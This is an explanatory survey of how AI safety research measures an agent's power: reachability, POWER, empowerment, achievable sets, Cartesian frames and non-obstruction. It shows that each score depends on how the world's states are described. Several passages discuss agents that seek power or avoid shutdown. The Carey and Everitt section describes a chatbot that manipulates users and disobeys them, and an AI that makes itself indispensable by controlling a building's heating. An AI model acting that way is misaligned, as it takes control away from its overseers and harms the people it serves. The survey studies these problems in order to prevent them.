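# Can power be measured without choosing a state representation?

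## Power measures and the descriptions they are computed on

In artificial intelligence research, a measure of power is a formula that scores a situation by how much an agent in it can bring about. The agent may be a robot, a program or a person. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate the idea with everyday cases. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, and would rather be free than in prison, even without planning what they would do with the corkscrew or the freedom. A power measure is meant to capture that general advantage without reference to any one goal.

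Two lines of work in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, rely on such formulas. One aims to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. The designer subtracts points when a robot's actions change what it could still achieve, so that it walks around a vase even though no rule mentions vases. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops a penalty of this kind. The other tries to predict what capable agents have in common. If a strong position helps with almost any goal, agents with very different goals may all seek strong positions and avoid shutdown. The same formulas can also help protect a principal, the person or group whose power the measurer cares about.

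Most of these formulas require someone to list the situations the world can be in. A room can be one entry or a thousand, depending on whether the list records where the dust lies. A measure is representation-dependent if its score changes when the same situation is described differently.

### States, actions and goals

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action taken, not on earlier history. The set S is the state representation. Two situations represented by the same state in S are identical in every later calculation.

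A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. A reward function R represents a goal by assigning each state a number, with higher numbers where the goal is better served. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. The value of a policy, given a starting state s and a goal R, is the expected total discounted reward from following it. The highest value that any policy achieves is the optimal value, V(s, R), also called attainable utility. It measures how well someone could pursue R from s.

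Power is supposed to exist before anyone chooses a goal, so *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a "rewardless" MDP, which has only states, actions and transitions, and then considers many goals at once. The list of states still limits which goals can be considered. If no state description mentions dust, no reward function can favour one dust pattern over another. Adding dust patterns to the descriptions adds goals about dust to the goals about everything else.

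### Three standard measures

Reachability is the simplest. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

Reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E stands for the expected value. The result is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ set to 1, delay stops mattering and the formula gives the highest probability with which any policy ever arrives at y. Adding this up over all the states on the list yields a score for x.

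Krakovna and her colleagues had a good reason to sum over the whole list of states. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could still return to one baseline state, so any irreversible act drew the maximum penalty, whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred. Their replacement, relative reachability, averages the loss of reachability over all states, each with weight 1/|S|, where |S| is the length of the list. They tried both penalties on a small grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent took the shortest route and jammed the box into a corner for good under the single-state penalty, but took a longer route and left the box movable under the averaged one. The sum cannot simply be dropped, because this scheme separates large accidents from small ones by the number of states lost, but it also makes the score depend on the length of the list.

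Average optimal value takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. It draws reward functions from some distribution and averages V(s, R) over the draws. Turner and colleagues normalise this average and write the result in capitals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The factor in front keeps the score finite as γ approaches 1, because the discounted number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), grows without limit. The distribution of rewards is a separate input. A common default draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. In one example using this default, a dead end scores 1/2, the expected value of a single draw, and a state where the agent can choose between two places to stay scores 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

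Reachability and attainable utility are closely related. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of penalties for side effects, expresses both as a weighted sum of changes in value over a set of goals. Relative reachability has one goal for each state in the state list, while the designer supplies the goals for the attainable-utility penalty in advance.

Empowerment comes from information theory. The capacity of a telephone line is the largest amount of information that can pass reliably from one end to the other. Empowerment applies the same quantity to a line that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes:

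Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

Here A is the action, O is the later observation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits an onlooker learns about the action by seeing the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions, so the score measures the agent's potential influence rather than its actual behavior. In a two-action example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), empowerment is zero in a state where both actions have the same outcome, greatest where each has a different outcome, and in between where the possible outcomes overlap. Salge and colleagues show that when outcomes are deterministic, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the agent can reach.

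### Two doors

A person stands before two doors, each of which locks behind anyone who goes through. The left door leads to one result, L, and the right door leads to a room where the person chooses between two results, R1 and R2. All the results are final, and the person can see which one has occurred. The scores below are for the position just inside each door.

With this description, the right door scores higher on every measure. It has two reachable results versus one, a POWER of 2/3 versus 1/2, and a capacity of 1 bit versus 0.

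Now suppose that the person behind the left door can scuff the dust on the floor into any of m patterns on the way to L. The person could always do this, but the list left out the dust. A fuller list replaces the entry L with m entries, one for each pattern. Splitting an entry this way is a refinement, and this one is controllable because the person chooses the pattern.

The left door now leads to m reachable results, so the capacity is log2(m) bits. Since every result is final, the best policy goes to the variant with the highest reward and stays, which gives V(s, R) = R(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) × (the highest of m rewards). The normalisation in POWER removes R(s) and the factor γ/(1 − γ), leaving only the expected value of the highest reward. The highest of m independent uniform draws falls below a number x with probability x^m, so its expected value is the integral of 1 − x^m from 0 to 1, or m/(m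 + 1).

| Position | Reachable results | POWER | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door, m = 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| Left door, m = 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |
| Left door, m = 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 1.585 bits |
| Left door, m = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 bits |
| Right door | 2 | 2/3 | 1 bit |

The doors tie at two patterns, and from three patterns on the left door scores higher on all three measures. The measures differ only in how large the distortion can get. POWER with these rewards can never exceed 1, and a thousand patterns already bring the left door to 0.999, while the count and the capacity grow without limit. Turner and colleagues report the same pair of figures, 3/4 against 2/3, for two positions in a small environment where the difference in options is real, and the calculation is the same when the third option is only another pattern of dust.

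A robot under a relative reachability penalty would act on the difference. The list has m + 5 entries, counting the starting point, the two positions just inside the doors and all the results. Going left puts four of them out of reach (the start, the right-hand room, R1 and R2), for a penalty of 4/(m + 5). Going right puts m + 2 out of reach, for a penalty of (m + 2)/(m + 5). With m = 1 the penalties are 4/6 and 3/6, so the robot has reason to go right, but with m = 3 they are 4/8 and 5/8, so it has reason to go left.

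A similar reversal came up in an interview on the podcast AXRP, when the host, Daniel Filan, asked Alexander Turner about the video game Pac-Man. If the final screen shows the player's score, the game can end in many different states, and an agent that cares only about the long run will, for most goals, avoid an early death. That tendency disappears if every game ends on the same "game over" screen. Turner accepted the point and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly. This may restore the tendency, but only by changing a different part of the model.

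Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the argument that most goals favour avoiding shutdown by changing how shutdown is represented. The argument rests on a theorem that compares options across permutations of the rewards, and many models represent shutdown as a single dead-end state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Given enough of these states, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland over staying active, even if the states are harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. Defenders of the argument could accept this result, but they would then be conceding that the danger has an easy fix. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see how alike the Dreamland states are, but they would then be giving up the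 state counting that the original conclusion depended on.

Dreamland is a less pure case than the dust because Thorstad gives the agent new places to go, so a defender can fairly say that the world has changed and the score should change too. The reply about similar states still applies to the dust, since the obvious objection to the m patterns is that they are too alike to count separately. Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* offers a different solution, in which the agent's own encodings of states and actions determine the list.

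Refinement can also be random. If a draught sets the dust pattern and each of the m patterns is equally likely, the person behind the left door reaches any given pattern with probability 1/m, so the undiscounted reachabilities of the results still add up to 1. POWER stays at 1/2 and capacity at 0. Only a cruder count of every result that might occur rises to m.

A draught does more harm behind the right door. Suppose it marks R1 and R2 with random patterns of dust. Capacity remains 1 bit, because anyone who sees the result can still tell which option the person took. But POWER falls, even though the person has lost nothing. Each option now leads to a random pattern, so its value is the average of several independent rewards. These averages cluster around 1/2, so choosing the better of two gains less. With two equally likely patterns for each result, the score drops from 2/3 to 37/60, about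 0.617, and with very many it approaches 1/2. By the same reasoning, a door with three results and a great deal of random dust has a lower POWER score than a door with two clean results.

### Four questions for any measure

Anyone who proposes to ground power in something other than raw states has to answer four questions. What must someone specify before the score is defined? Does the score stay the same under renaming? Does it stay the same under refinement, both when the added detail is controllable and when it is random? Who or what determines the choice that remains?

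The three standard measures all need a list of actions and a list of states or observations. Reachability also needs a discount rate and a weight for each state, even if the weights are all equal. POWER needs a discount rate and a distribution over rewards. Empowerment needs a horizon, the number of steps between acting and observing. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, so it does not converge as the horizon grows.

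Renaming changes the labels on the states and nothing else, as if the builder swapped the signs on R1 and R2. It doesn't affect a bare count or capacity. It also doesn't affect POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed, because shuffling the states leaves such a distribution unchanged. With other distributions the labels can matter a great deal. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the dead end carries a reward, the dead end has the highest POWER. However, a score that doesn't depend on labels also doesn't reflect which options a person has. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot that takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place. Empowerment could be the same before and after, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would not count the loss of the sushi.

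The example of the two doors already showed how the three measures respond to refinement when they are computed on raw states. All three change when the person controls the variants. When chance controls them, only POWER changes, while capacity and the sum of reachabilities stay the same.

Who fixes the remaining choice is a less mathematical question, which Filan raised in the AXRP interview with the example of the air in a room. One can describe the air by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule, and a robot that preserved its ability to achieve random goals about molecules might protect nothing that people care about. Turner thought neither description was right. He would state the goals in the same kind of terms as the task the designers had in mind, which probably means objects. When Filan asked whether the right level of description was therefore the part that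 had to come from human values, Turner agreed. On that account, the designer fixes the choice by judging what matters.

### Invariance and freedom from choice

The two-door scores become invariant under dust refinement if results that differ only in their dust count as one outcome, where an outcome is whatever the measure treats as a distinct result. The left door then has one outcome and the right door has two, whatever the value of m. The scores still depend on a choice, because someone had to decide that dust makes no difference and that the difference between R1 and R2 does. A person who cares only about which door they went through would merge R1 and R2 as well, and the doors would tie at one outcome each.

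The dust is sometimes relevant, though. If a guard looks in later and the person can use the patterns to signal for help, three patterns may be worth more than the choice between R1 and R2, and the ranking at m = 3 is the right one. The transition function into the final results can be exactly the same whether or not the patterns matter. The difference is in what the patterns mean to someone, so a formula that uses only the states and transitions of this small model cannot tell a spurious refinement from a real one.

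Invariance is therefore always relative to a class of redescriptions, such as relabelling or splitting by dust. A measure can be invariant under one class and depend entirely on the description under another. The bare count, for example, stays the same under every renaming but changes with a single controllable split. Freedom from choice is a stronger property, since it requires that nobody has to choose any part of the description. This property does not make a measure useful, because a formula that assigned zero to every situation would have it.

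Relocation falls between these extremes. A measure stops depending on the state list but comes to depend in the same way on something else that someone must choose. For example, Krakovna and colleagues note that people care more about reaching some states than others, and suggest that each state could have its own weight, learned from human feedback. If L has a weight of 1, shared equally among its m variants, the left door's weighted total is 1 for every m. The dust then no longer matters, but a different set of weights can put either door ahead. This may still be progress, because a principal can say how much L matters compared with R1, but nobody can go through every state of the world and decide which differences count.

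## Power as the set of outcome distributions a person can bring about

A principal may at least be able to write a short list of results worth telling apart. For the person at the two doors, the list might be L, R1 and R2, leaving out the dust. A person's power then depends on how likely they can make each result, not on the states they pass through on the way.

### Building the achievable set

The measurer starts with a finite set of outcomes and a rule that assigns every complete course of events to exactly one of them. In the door example, the rule assigns all m dust patterns behind the left door to the outcome L.

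Given the person's starting position, a policy and the transition function together assign a probability to every course of events. Adding up the probabilities of all the courses of events that count as R1 gives the chance that the policy ends in R1, and the same goes for the other outcomes. Each policy therefore corresponds to a point, which is a list of chances, one per outcome, that sum to 1. The achievable set D contains the points of all the policies open to the person, including policies that begin with a coin toss.

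D is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, because a person can use coin tosses to choose between policies. Suppose one policy leads to the point d and another to d′. A person who follows the first with probability λ, and otherwise the second, gets λd + (1 − λ)d′, which lies on the segment between d and d′. If the numbers of states, actions and steps are finite, D is also closed (it includes its boundary), because it is the solid figure whose corners come from a finite number of policies without coin tosses.

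With the chances written in the order (L, R1, R2), the left door's achievable set is the single point (1, 0, 0), and the right door's achievable set is the line segment from (0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1). For a person who has not yet chosen a door, the achievable set is the whole triangle with these three points as corners.

When each dust pattern counted as a separate outcome, the left door's set had m corners and grew with every new pattern. Merging the patterns adds their probabilities together, so all m corners become the same point. Merging also removes the effect of a draught behind the right door, since two dusty versions of R1 with probability 1/2 each add up to certainty of R1. If each of the three outcomes gets an independent uniform utility, the left door scores 1/2 and the right door 2/3, as they did originally, for any m and any draught.

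POWER already has this structure, with states in place of outcomes. Turner and colleagues represent each policy by a "visit distribution", which records the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. A policy's value is the sum, over states, of that time multiplied by the state's reward. Some policies can be left out of the calculation. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, no reward function makes it strictly better to alternate between them, because the visit distribution for alternating lies between the two for staying.

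### Comparing positions without weights

If one achievable set contains another, the person with the larger set can do everything the other can. A standard fact about convex sets makes this comparison stronger than it looks. Let u be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and let best(D, u) be the highest expected utility of any point in D. For closed convex sets D and D′:

D contains D′ exactly when best(D, u) ≥ best(D′, u) for every u.

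If D contains D′, then best(D, u) is at least best(D′, u) for every utility function u, because a maximum over a larger set cannot be lower. Conversely, suppose D′ has a point x that D lacks. Because D is closed and convex, a flat surface can separate x from D. The vector perpendicular to that surface, pointing toward x, has one number for each outcome, so it is a utility function u. Expected utility under u is higher at x than at any point in D, so best(D′, u) is greater than best(D, u). Therefore, if D is at least as good as D′ for every utility function, D must contain D′.

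One set therefore contains another exactly when nobody, whatever they want, would be worse off with the first. This test doesn't require weighing outcomes against each other or estimating how likely different goals are. It also accounts for the power to prevent things. Suppose one person can make a gate open with any probability from 0 to 0.9, and another with any probability from 0 to 0.6. The first range contains the second. But if a faulty latch opens the first person's gate one time in ten whatever they do, their range is 0.1 to 0.9, and neither range contains the other. Someone who needs the gate shut would then prefer the second range, because it includes 0.

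Merging outcomes never reverses a ranking by inclusion. It adds the probabilities of the merged outcomes in every distribution in both sets, so a set that contained the other still contains it. The two sets may become equal, and sets that couldn't be ranked before may become ranked. For example, if the measurer treats L and R1 as the same result, the right door's set contains the left door's.

Splitting an outcome L into variants can undo a ranking, but only if the two positions give different access to those variants. The ranking survives if chance splits L in the same proportions wherever L occurs, or if anyone who can reach L can choose freely among its variants. It fails if L always comes with a swept floor when reached from one position and a dusty floor when reached from the other. The positions do differ in that case, although the difference may not matter to anybody.

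However, inclusion leaves many pairs unranked, including the two doors. The point (1, 0, 0) is not on the right door's line, and a person who wants L should go left. Extra dust patterns never rank the left door higher, but the right door does not rank higher either. A position with a thousand possible results does not outrank a position with a single result that is not among them. Almost every irreversible choice permanently gives up some outcome, so inclusion cannot rank the options in most of the choices that a power measure is supposed to help with.

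### From a set to a number

Averaging best(D, u) over many utility functions gives every set a number. If one set contains another, its average is at least as high whatever the distribution of utilities, because the larger set does at least as well under every utility function. The average also ranks sets when neither contains the other, but that ranking depends on the distribution. Counting the goals a person can reach also gives a number, and some axioms for ranking sets of options can be satisfied only by counting.

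Suppose a person can choose either of two outcomes with certainty, and the outcomes' utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The utility of the better outcome averages 2/3, as for the right door. Now suppose one outcome is divided into two variants that are equally likely to occur by chance, each with its own utility. The person can still do only what they could before. But choosing the divided outcome is now worth y, the average of two draws, while the other outcome is still worth a single draw x.

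For a fixed y, x falls below y with probability y, and the person then takes y. Otherwise the person takes x, which contributes (1 − y²)/2. The expected value of the better option is

y² + (1 − y²)/2 = (1 + y²)/2.

The expected value of y² is the variance of y plus the square of its mean, or 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. The score is therefore (1 + 7/24)/2 = 31/48, about 0.646. With k equally likely variants, the score is 5/8 + 1/(24k), which falls as the description gets finer.

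| Treatment of one of the two outcomes | Average best utility |
|---|---|
| Undivided | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Two variants, chance picks | 31/48 ≈ 0.646 |
| Very many variants, chance picks | approaches 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Two variants, the person picks | 3/4 = 0.750 |

A drop of 0.02 is enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose that in another position the person can either have W for certain or try for V, with a 90% chance of getting V and a 10% chance of getting W. Trying is worthwhile whenever V has the higher utility, and the expected gain is 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.15, so the position scores 1/2 + 0.15 = 0.65. A choice between two certain outcomes scores higher, at 0.667, but the same choice scores lower, at 0.646, once its description includes a coin landing heads or tails on the way to one of the outcomes.

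The measurer can repair this in two ways. One is to give both variants the same utility in every draw, which brings the score back to 2/3. The other is to give the undivided outcome's utility the distribution of an average of two uniform draws instead of one draw, which gives 31/48 under both descriptions. Both repairs require someone to know which fine outcomes belong to which coarse one and to adjust the utilities to match. The dependence therefore moves from how states are divided to how outcomes are divided and which utilities they are given.

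### Outcome lotteries and the counting of copies

Turner and colleagues avoid committing to one distribution of rewards. They start from any reward function and form its orbit, which is the set of all versions made by shuffling the same rewards among the states. They then compare two positions, A and B, by counting the versions under which each gives the agent more POWER. Their theorem says that A's count is at least as high as B's if A's set of visit distributions contains a copy of B's. A copy is the same set after some pairs of states have swapped names, and it can leave out visit distributions that are never strictly best.

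This is inclusion with renaming allowed, and it settles the case of the two doors. Swapping L with R1 moves the left door's point onto the end of the right door's line, so the right door is best for at least as many goals as the left door. But the swap gives equal weight to a goal that favors L and the matching goal that favors R1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. They also point out that the comparisons are pairwise. Most reward distributions may rank a dead end below a small loop, and most may rank the small loop below a larger one, even if fewer than half rank all three in that order.

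These results assume that rewards are defined on states and that agents choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop both assumptions. An outcome can be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of an object. The agent chooses among outcome lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, as are the points in an achievable set.

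They replace optimality with retargetability. A decision procedure takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a probability for each outcome. It is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. A procedure that picks A regardless of its parameter is not retargetable. If n permutations each do this, and no two ever produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

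In their small example, Pac-Man can end up caught by a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A utility maximiser runs into the ghost in the two cases where death has utility 10 and survives in the other four. In each case that favours death, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's gives a case that favours survival, so n is 2. Procedures that choose well only some of the time, or that minimise utility, show the same kind of tendency.

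The theorem doesn't fix how many outcomes death counts as, so splitting death into several outcomes can reverse the majority, as extra shutdown states did in Thorstad's Dreamland. If the player can choose which of three corners to be caught in, and the list of outcomes records the corner, three of the five outcomes are deaths. When all five have different utilities, a death ranks highest in three-fifths of the orderings. If chance picks the corner instead, going to the ghost is a lottery with a 1/3 chance of each death. No renaming of outcomes turns that lottery into a certain cherry, so neither side contains a copy of the other and the theorem about copies doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues had already warned that irregular randomness makes their similarity conditions hard to meet.

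In a larger example, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* will leave the first room. They first take the outcome to be the image on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more images are possible outside the room than inside, partly because the screen also displays the score and the inventory. The multiplier n is the number of images that require leaving divided by the number that do not, rounded down, so it is very large. They then consider rewards that depend only on which items the agent is carrying. An agent that can explore the next three rooms can end up with only a few inventories, and the argument uses a single swap between the values of the key and the sword, which gives a multiplier of 1. The strength of the result depends on whether the outcomes are screens or inventories, even though the rooms are the same.

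Using the finest possible list of outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an outcome is the complete sequence of buttons the player presses over T steps, with k buttons available at every step. The player can still press buttons after Pac-Man is caught, even though they do nothing. Every opening move therefore leads to k^(T−1) possible outcomes, so moves that keep Pac-Man alive have no advantage over moves that get him caught at once.

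The fact that most goals favour an option is also weak evidence that any particular agent will choose it, and the size of an achievable set bears only on what an agent could do. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent realise many of its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

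### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, developed a formalism that deals only with what someone could do. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts, a set of environments and a function that gives the world resulting from each pair of act and environment. A "world" can be a complete history or a coarse summary of one. Written as a matrix, a frame has a row for each act, a column for each environment and a world in every cell.

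Here is a frame for the person who has not yet chosen a door. The dust behind the left door can lie in either of two patterns, and if a draught blows, it always leaves pattern 2.

| Act | Still air | Draught |
|---|---|---|
| Go left, scuff pattern 1 | L1 | L2 |
| Go left, scuff pattern 2 | L2 | L2 |
| Go left, scuff pattern 2 with the other foot | L2 | L2 |
| Go right, take R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Go right, take R2 | R2 | R2 |

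The two rows for pattern 2 are identical. Garrabrant and his co-authors treat acts that produce the same world in every environment as one act, and environments that produce the same world under every act as one environment. Deleting the duplicates, which they call the biextensional collapse, leaves four rows and two columns. A designer can then no longer inflate the person's options by listing the same act twice. But if the worlds recorded which foot made the pattern, the two rows would differ and both would stay.

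In the slides *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) says that a person can ensure a set of worlds S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. The person controls S if they can do both. In the matrix above, the person can ensure L2, R1 or R2. They cannot ensure L1, because the draught may spoil the pattern, but they can prevent it by choosing any other row.

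Next, let a function p send both L1 and L2 to L and leave R1 and R2 alone. Applying p to every cell gives a frame over the coarser worlds:

| Act | Still air | Draught |
|---|---|---|
| Go left, scuff pattern 1 | L | L |
| Go left, scuff pattern 2 | L | L |
| Go right, take R1 | R1 | R1 |
| Go right, take R2 | R2 | R2 |

The two left-hand rows are now identical, and so are the two columns. Collapsing the duplicates leaves a single column with the entries L, R1 and R2. The draught has disappeared from the model along with the dust, because it no longer affects anything recorded in the worlds. Garrabrant and his co-authors give an example in which a person can ask for chocolate in four environments, which differ in what fruit is available and whether there is any chocolate. If the worlds include only how much the person enjoys the snack, and the person enjoys the two fruits equally, the four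 environments reduce to two.

In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a post in the series that introduced the formalism, Garrabrant shows what is preserved in moving from a fine frame to a coarse one. If a person can ensure a set of worlds in the fine frame, they can ensure its image in the coarse one. The converse holds when an event has an exact counterpart at both levels. For example, "the person went left" is {L1, L2} in the fine frame and {L} in the coarse one, and the person can ensure it in both. L1 has no exact counterpart. The person can ensure its image, L, but not L1, so the coarse frame is not enough to tell whether they control the pattern. Frames that differ at the fine level can also become equivalent at the coarse level.

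What a person can observe is less stable when the description changes. Garrabrant defines observing an event as being able to follow one act if the event holds and another if it does not. In his example, a computer receives a number and must say whether it is prime. It can calculate the answer, which heats it up, or give a fixed answer and stay cool. If the worlds record only whether the number is prime and what the computer answers, the computer can observe primality. If they also record heat, it cannot, even though primality can still be stated in that description, because no strategy answers correctly for every number while staying as cool as the two fixed answers.

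Frames also have their own version of inclusion, called a morphism. A morphism from a frame C to a frame D matches each act in C with an act in D, and each environment in D with an environment in C, so that matched pairs produce the same world. Garrabrant interprets a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. D's agent can ensure anything that C's agent can. When a driver discovers a new country road, the new frame keeps every row of the old one and adds another, so there is a morphism from the old frame to the new one. There is no morphism in either direction between the left-door and right-door frames because they have no world in common, so they remain unranked, as they were under inclusion.

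### What a frame takes as given

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats three things as basic: the agent's ability to choose freely among options, the ways those options can correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in a coarse model. Each frame divides the world into an agent and an environment, and many such divisions can fit the same set of worlds.

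That list contains no probabilities, so an agent can ensure an outcome only if some option of the agent's produces it in every possible environment. Garrabrant describes an agent who decides whether to carry an umbrella and can see the weather first. He then adds an environment in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing, however unlikely the meteor is. Deleting the meteor's column restores the agent's control, and the theory has an operation for doing so, but someone has to decide that the meteor can be ignored.

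Assigning probabilities to the environments would turn a frame into an achievable set. If the draught blows one time in ten, scuffing pattern 1 becomes a lottery with a 0.9 chance of L1 and a 0.1 chance of L2. Converting every row to a lottery in this way and adding all mixtures of those lotteries gives an achievable set whose outcomes are the worlds. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave to future work how a probability measure over environments interacts with the rest of the theory.

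The set of possible worlds is also a problem under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as a distant digit of π. A frame needs a set of worlds that could all have come about, but only one value of the digit is possible, even for someone who has not calculated it. Garrabrant's notes on open problems list extending frames to such cases as a major one.

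Even where the possible worlds are clear, someone must choose how coarsely to describe them. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild connect this choice to the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of "small worlds", the simplified decision problems that people can handle. The best act in a small world may not be the best in a larger one that includes more detail. Frames can express both the small-world and large-world problems and relate them, but the function p has to come from outside. Merging L1 and L2 would erase the person's signal to the guard, and the coarse matrix would not show the loss.

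## Power as the number of goals a person can reach

One position's achievable set contains another's only if the first position is at least as good for every possible goal, and few pairs of positions meet this condition. A weaker test compares positions only on a list of goals that matter. In 2020 Turner proposed such a test, called non-obstruction, to judge whether switching on an AI would leave people worse off.

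### Comparing positions goal by goal

Let G be a set of goals. For each goal g in G, suppose that the person wants g and acts accordingly, once with the AI on and once with it off. V(on, g) and V(off, g) are the expected values of what follows, as judged by g. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to G if

V(on, g) ≥ V(off, g) for every g in G.

The values depend on what the person would actually do, so an AI that tricks the person into bad decisions can be obstructive even if it leaves all their options open. If the person always found the best policy, and G contained every utility function over outcomes, the test would be the same as inclusion.

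Whether a machine passes depends on which goals are in G, not on how many there are. Suppose a robot opens a third door, with ten new results behind it, but also sweeps the floor behind the left door. If no goal in G involves dust, the robot passes. If G contains the single goal of leaving the dust in pattern 2, the robot fails, however many doors it opens. Adding a thousand more goals about dust would not change that. Splitting a goal into many variants therefore can't inflate a score, as it can when the measurer counts goals, but a machine fails if it obstructs even one variant. With a fine enough list, almost any machine fails, because its motor will slightly disturb the air and make some pattern of dust less likely. Turner leaves out goals that he considers silly, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, which every AI obstructs.

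The veto also rules out trades that most people would accept, such as a slight loss on one goal in return for large gains on all the others. Tolerating small losses would allow some of these trades, but then someone has to choose the limit.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse a version of the test for AI systems that a person can ask to shut down. The AI acts, the person decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then complies or doesn't. Each entry on the list is a possible change in the person, made up of a new utility function and the change in behaviour that goes with it, since someone who came to like a chatbot would probably stop asking it to shut down. The AI passes if, for every entry, its policy gives the person at least as much expected utility as shutdown would.

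In the paper's example, designers trained a chatbot to keep people talking. One possible policy is to manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user asks. In this model the chatbot can still work out the user's real wishes, so it shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it. The chatbot passes if the list of utility functions contains only the user's original one. But if the list also includes a user who wants to be obeyed, the chatbot fails, because the same policy gives that user an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

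Carey and Everitt also prove what a very rich list would require of an AI. They call a person vigilant if the person requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, continuing looks worse than stopping. An AI is non-obstructive for every change that leaves a vigilant person vigilant if and only if it always obeys a shutdown request and ensures that the person is vigilant. One direction of the proof takes any lapse in obedience or vigilance and constructs a utility function that makes the lapse as bad as necessary. The result therefore requires a list rich enough to contain that function, and a disobedient AI may count as non-obstructive on a shorter one.

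The comparison with shutdown also requires choosing a baseline. Turner's is a world where nobody switched the AI on, while Carey and Everitt's is shutdown after the AI has acted. An AI could pass their test by making itself indispensable, such as by taking over a building's heating so that shutting it down would leave the residents in the cold. They rule this out with a separate condition, caution, which requires that shutdown never leave the person below a neutral level of utility.

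Non-obstruction is a yes-or-no test. If a robot could open either of two doors for someone, and opening either one wouldn't obstruct any goal on the list, the robot can't use the test to choose between them.

### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, give a numerical measure that a robot could use to make such choices. They want the robot to increase people's power without having to guess what anyone wants. The robot needs a model of the world, a set G of goals that a person might have, and a model of how the person would pursue each goal, including the mistakes they would make.

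A goal is a set of states, and a person attains it by reaching any one of them. "Stay dry" might be the set of all states in which the person is dry, whatever else is true. G must meet one condition, called coverage, which is that every state belongs to at least one goal. This condition is very weak, because even a list with just one goal, containing every state, satisfies it, and everybody then has zero power in every state.

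The person's capability to attain g from state s is

- C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to g;
- C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g;
- C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise.

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation assumes that the person acts as the model predicts for someone who wants g. The model also predicts how the robot and other people behave. Expanding the recursion gives E[γ^N], the formula for reachability, except that the target is a set of states and predicted behaviour replaces the best policy.

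Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

I(s) = log2 of the sum, over all g in G, of C(s, g)^ζ.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so a goal that the person attains half the time contributes less than half as much as one the person is sure to attain. Ignoring discounting, someone who is sure to attain whichever of k goals they are given has log2(k) bits of power.

Goals are sets of states, so if the measurer splits a state into variants but keeps the goals the same, each goal that contained the state now contains all its variants. The probability of attaining each goal doesn't change, provided that the model predicts the same behaviour, so the measure I doesn't change either. Adding detail to the state list therefore has no effect on the measure, but adding detail to the goals can change it.

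### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive much of the measure from axioms. The axioms for capability require, among other things, that C depends only on the probabilities of different courses of events, is zero exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal, and increases with the capabilities at the next step. These axioms imply that C is some increasing function of an average taken over the next states, but they don't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms about refining the model to determine it, but decided that these would need too much additional notation. They chose the simplest function instead, which multiplies the average by γ.

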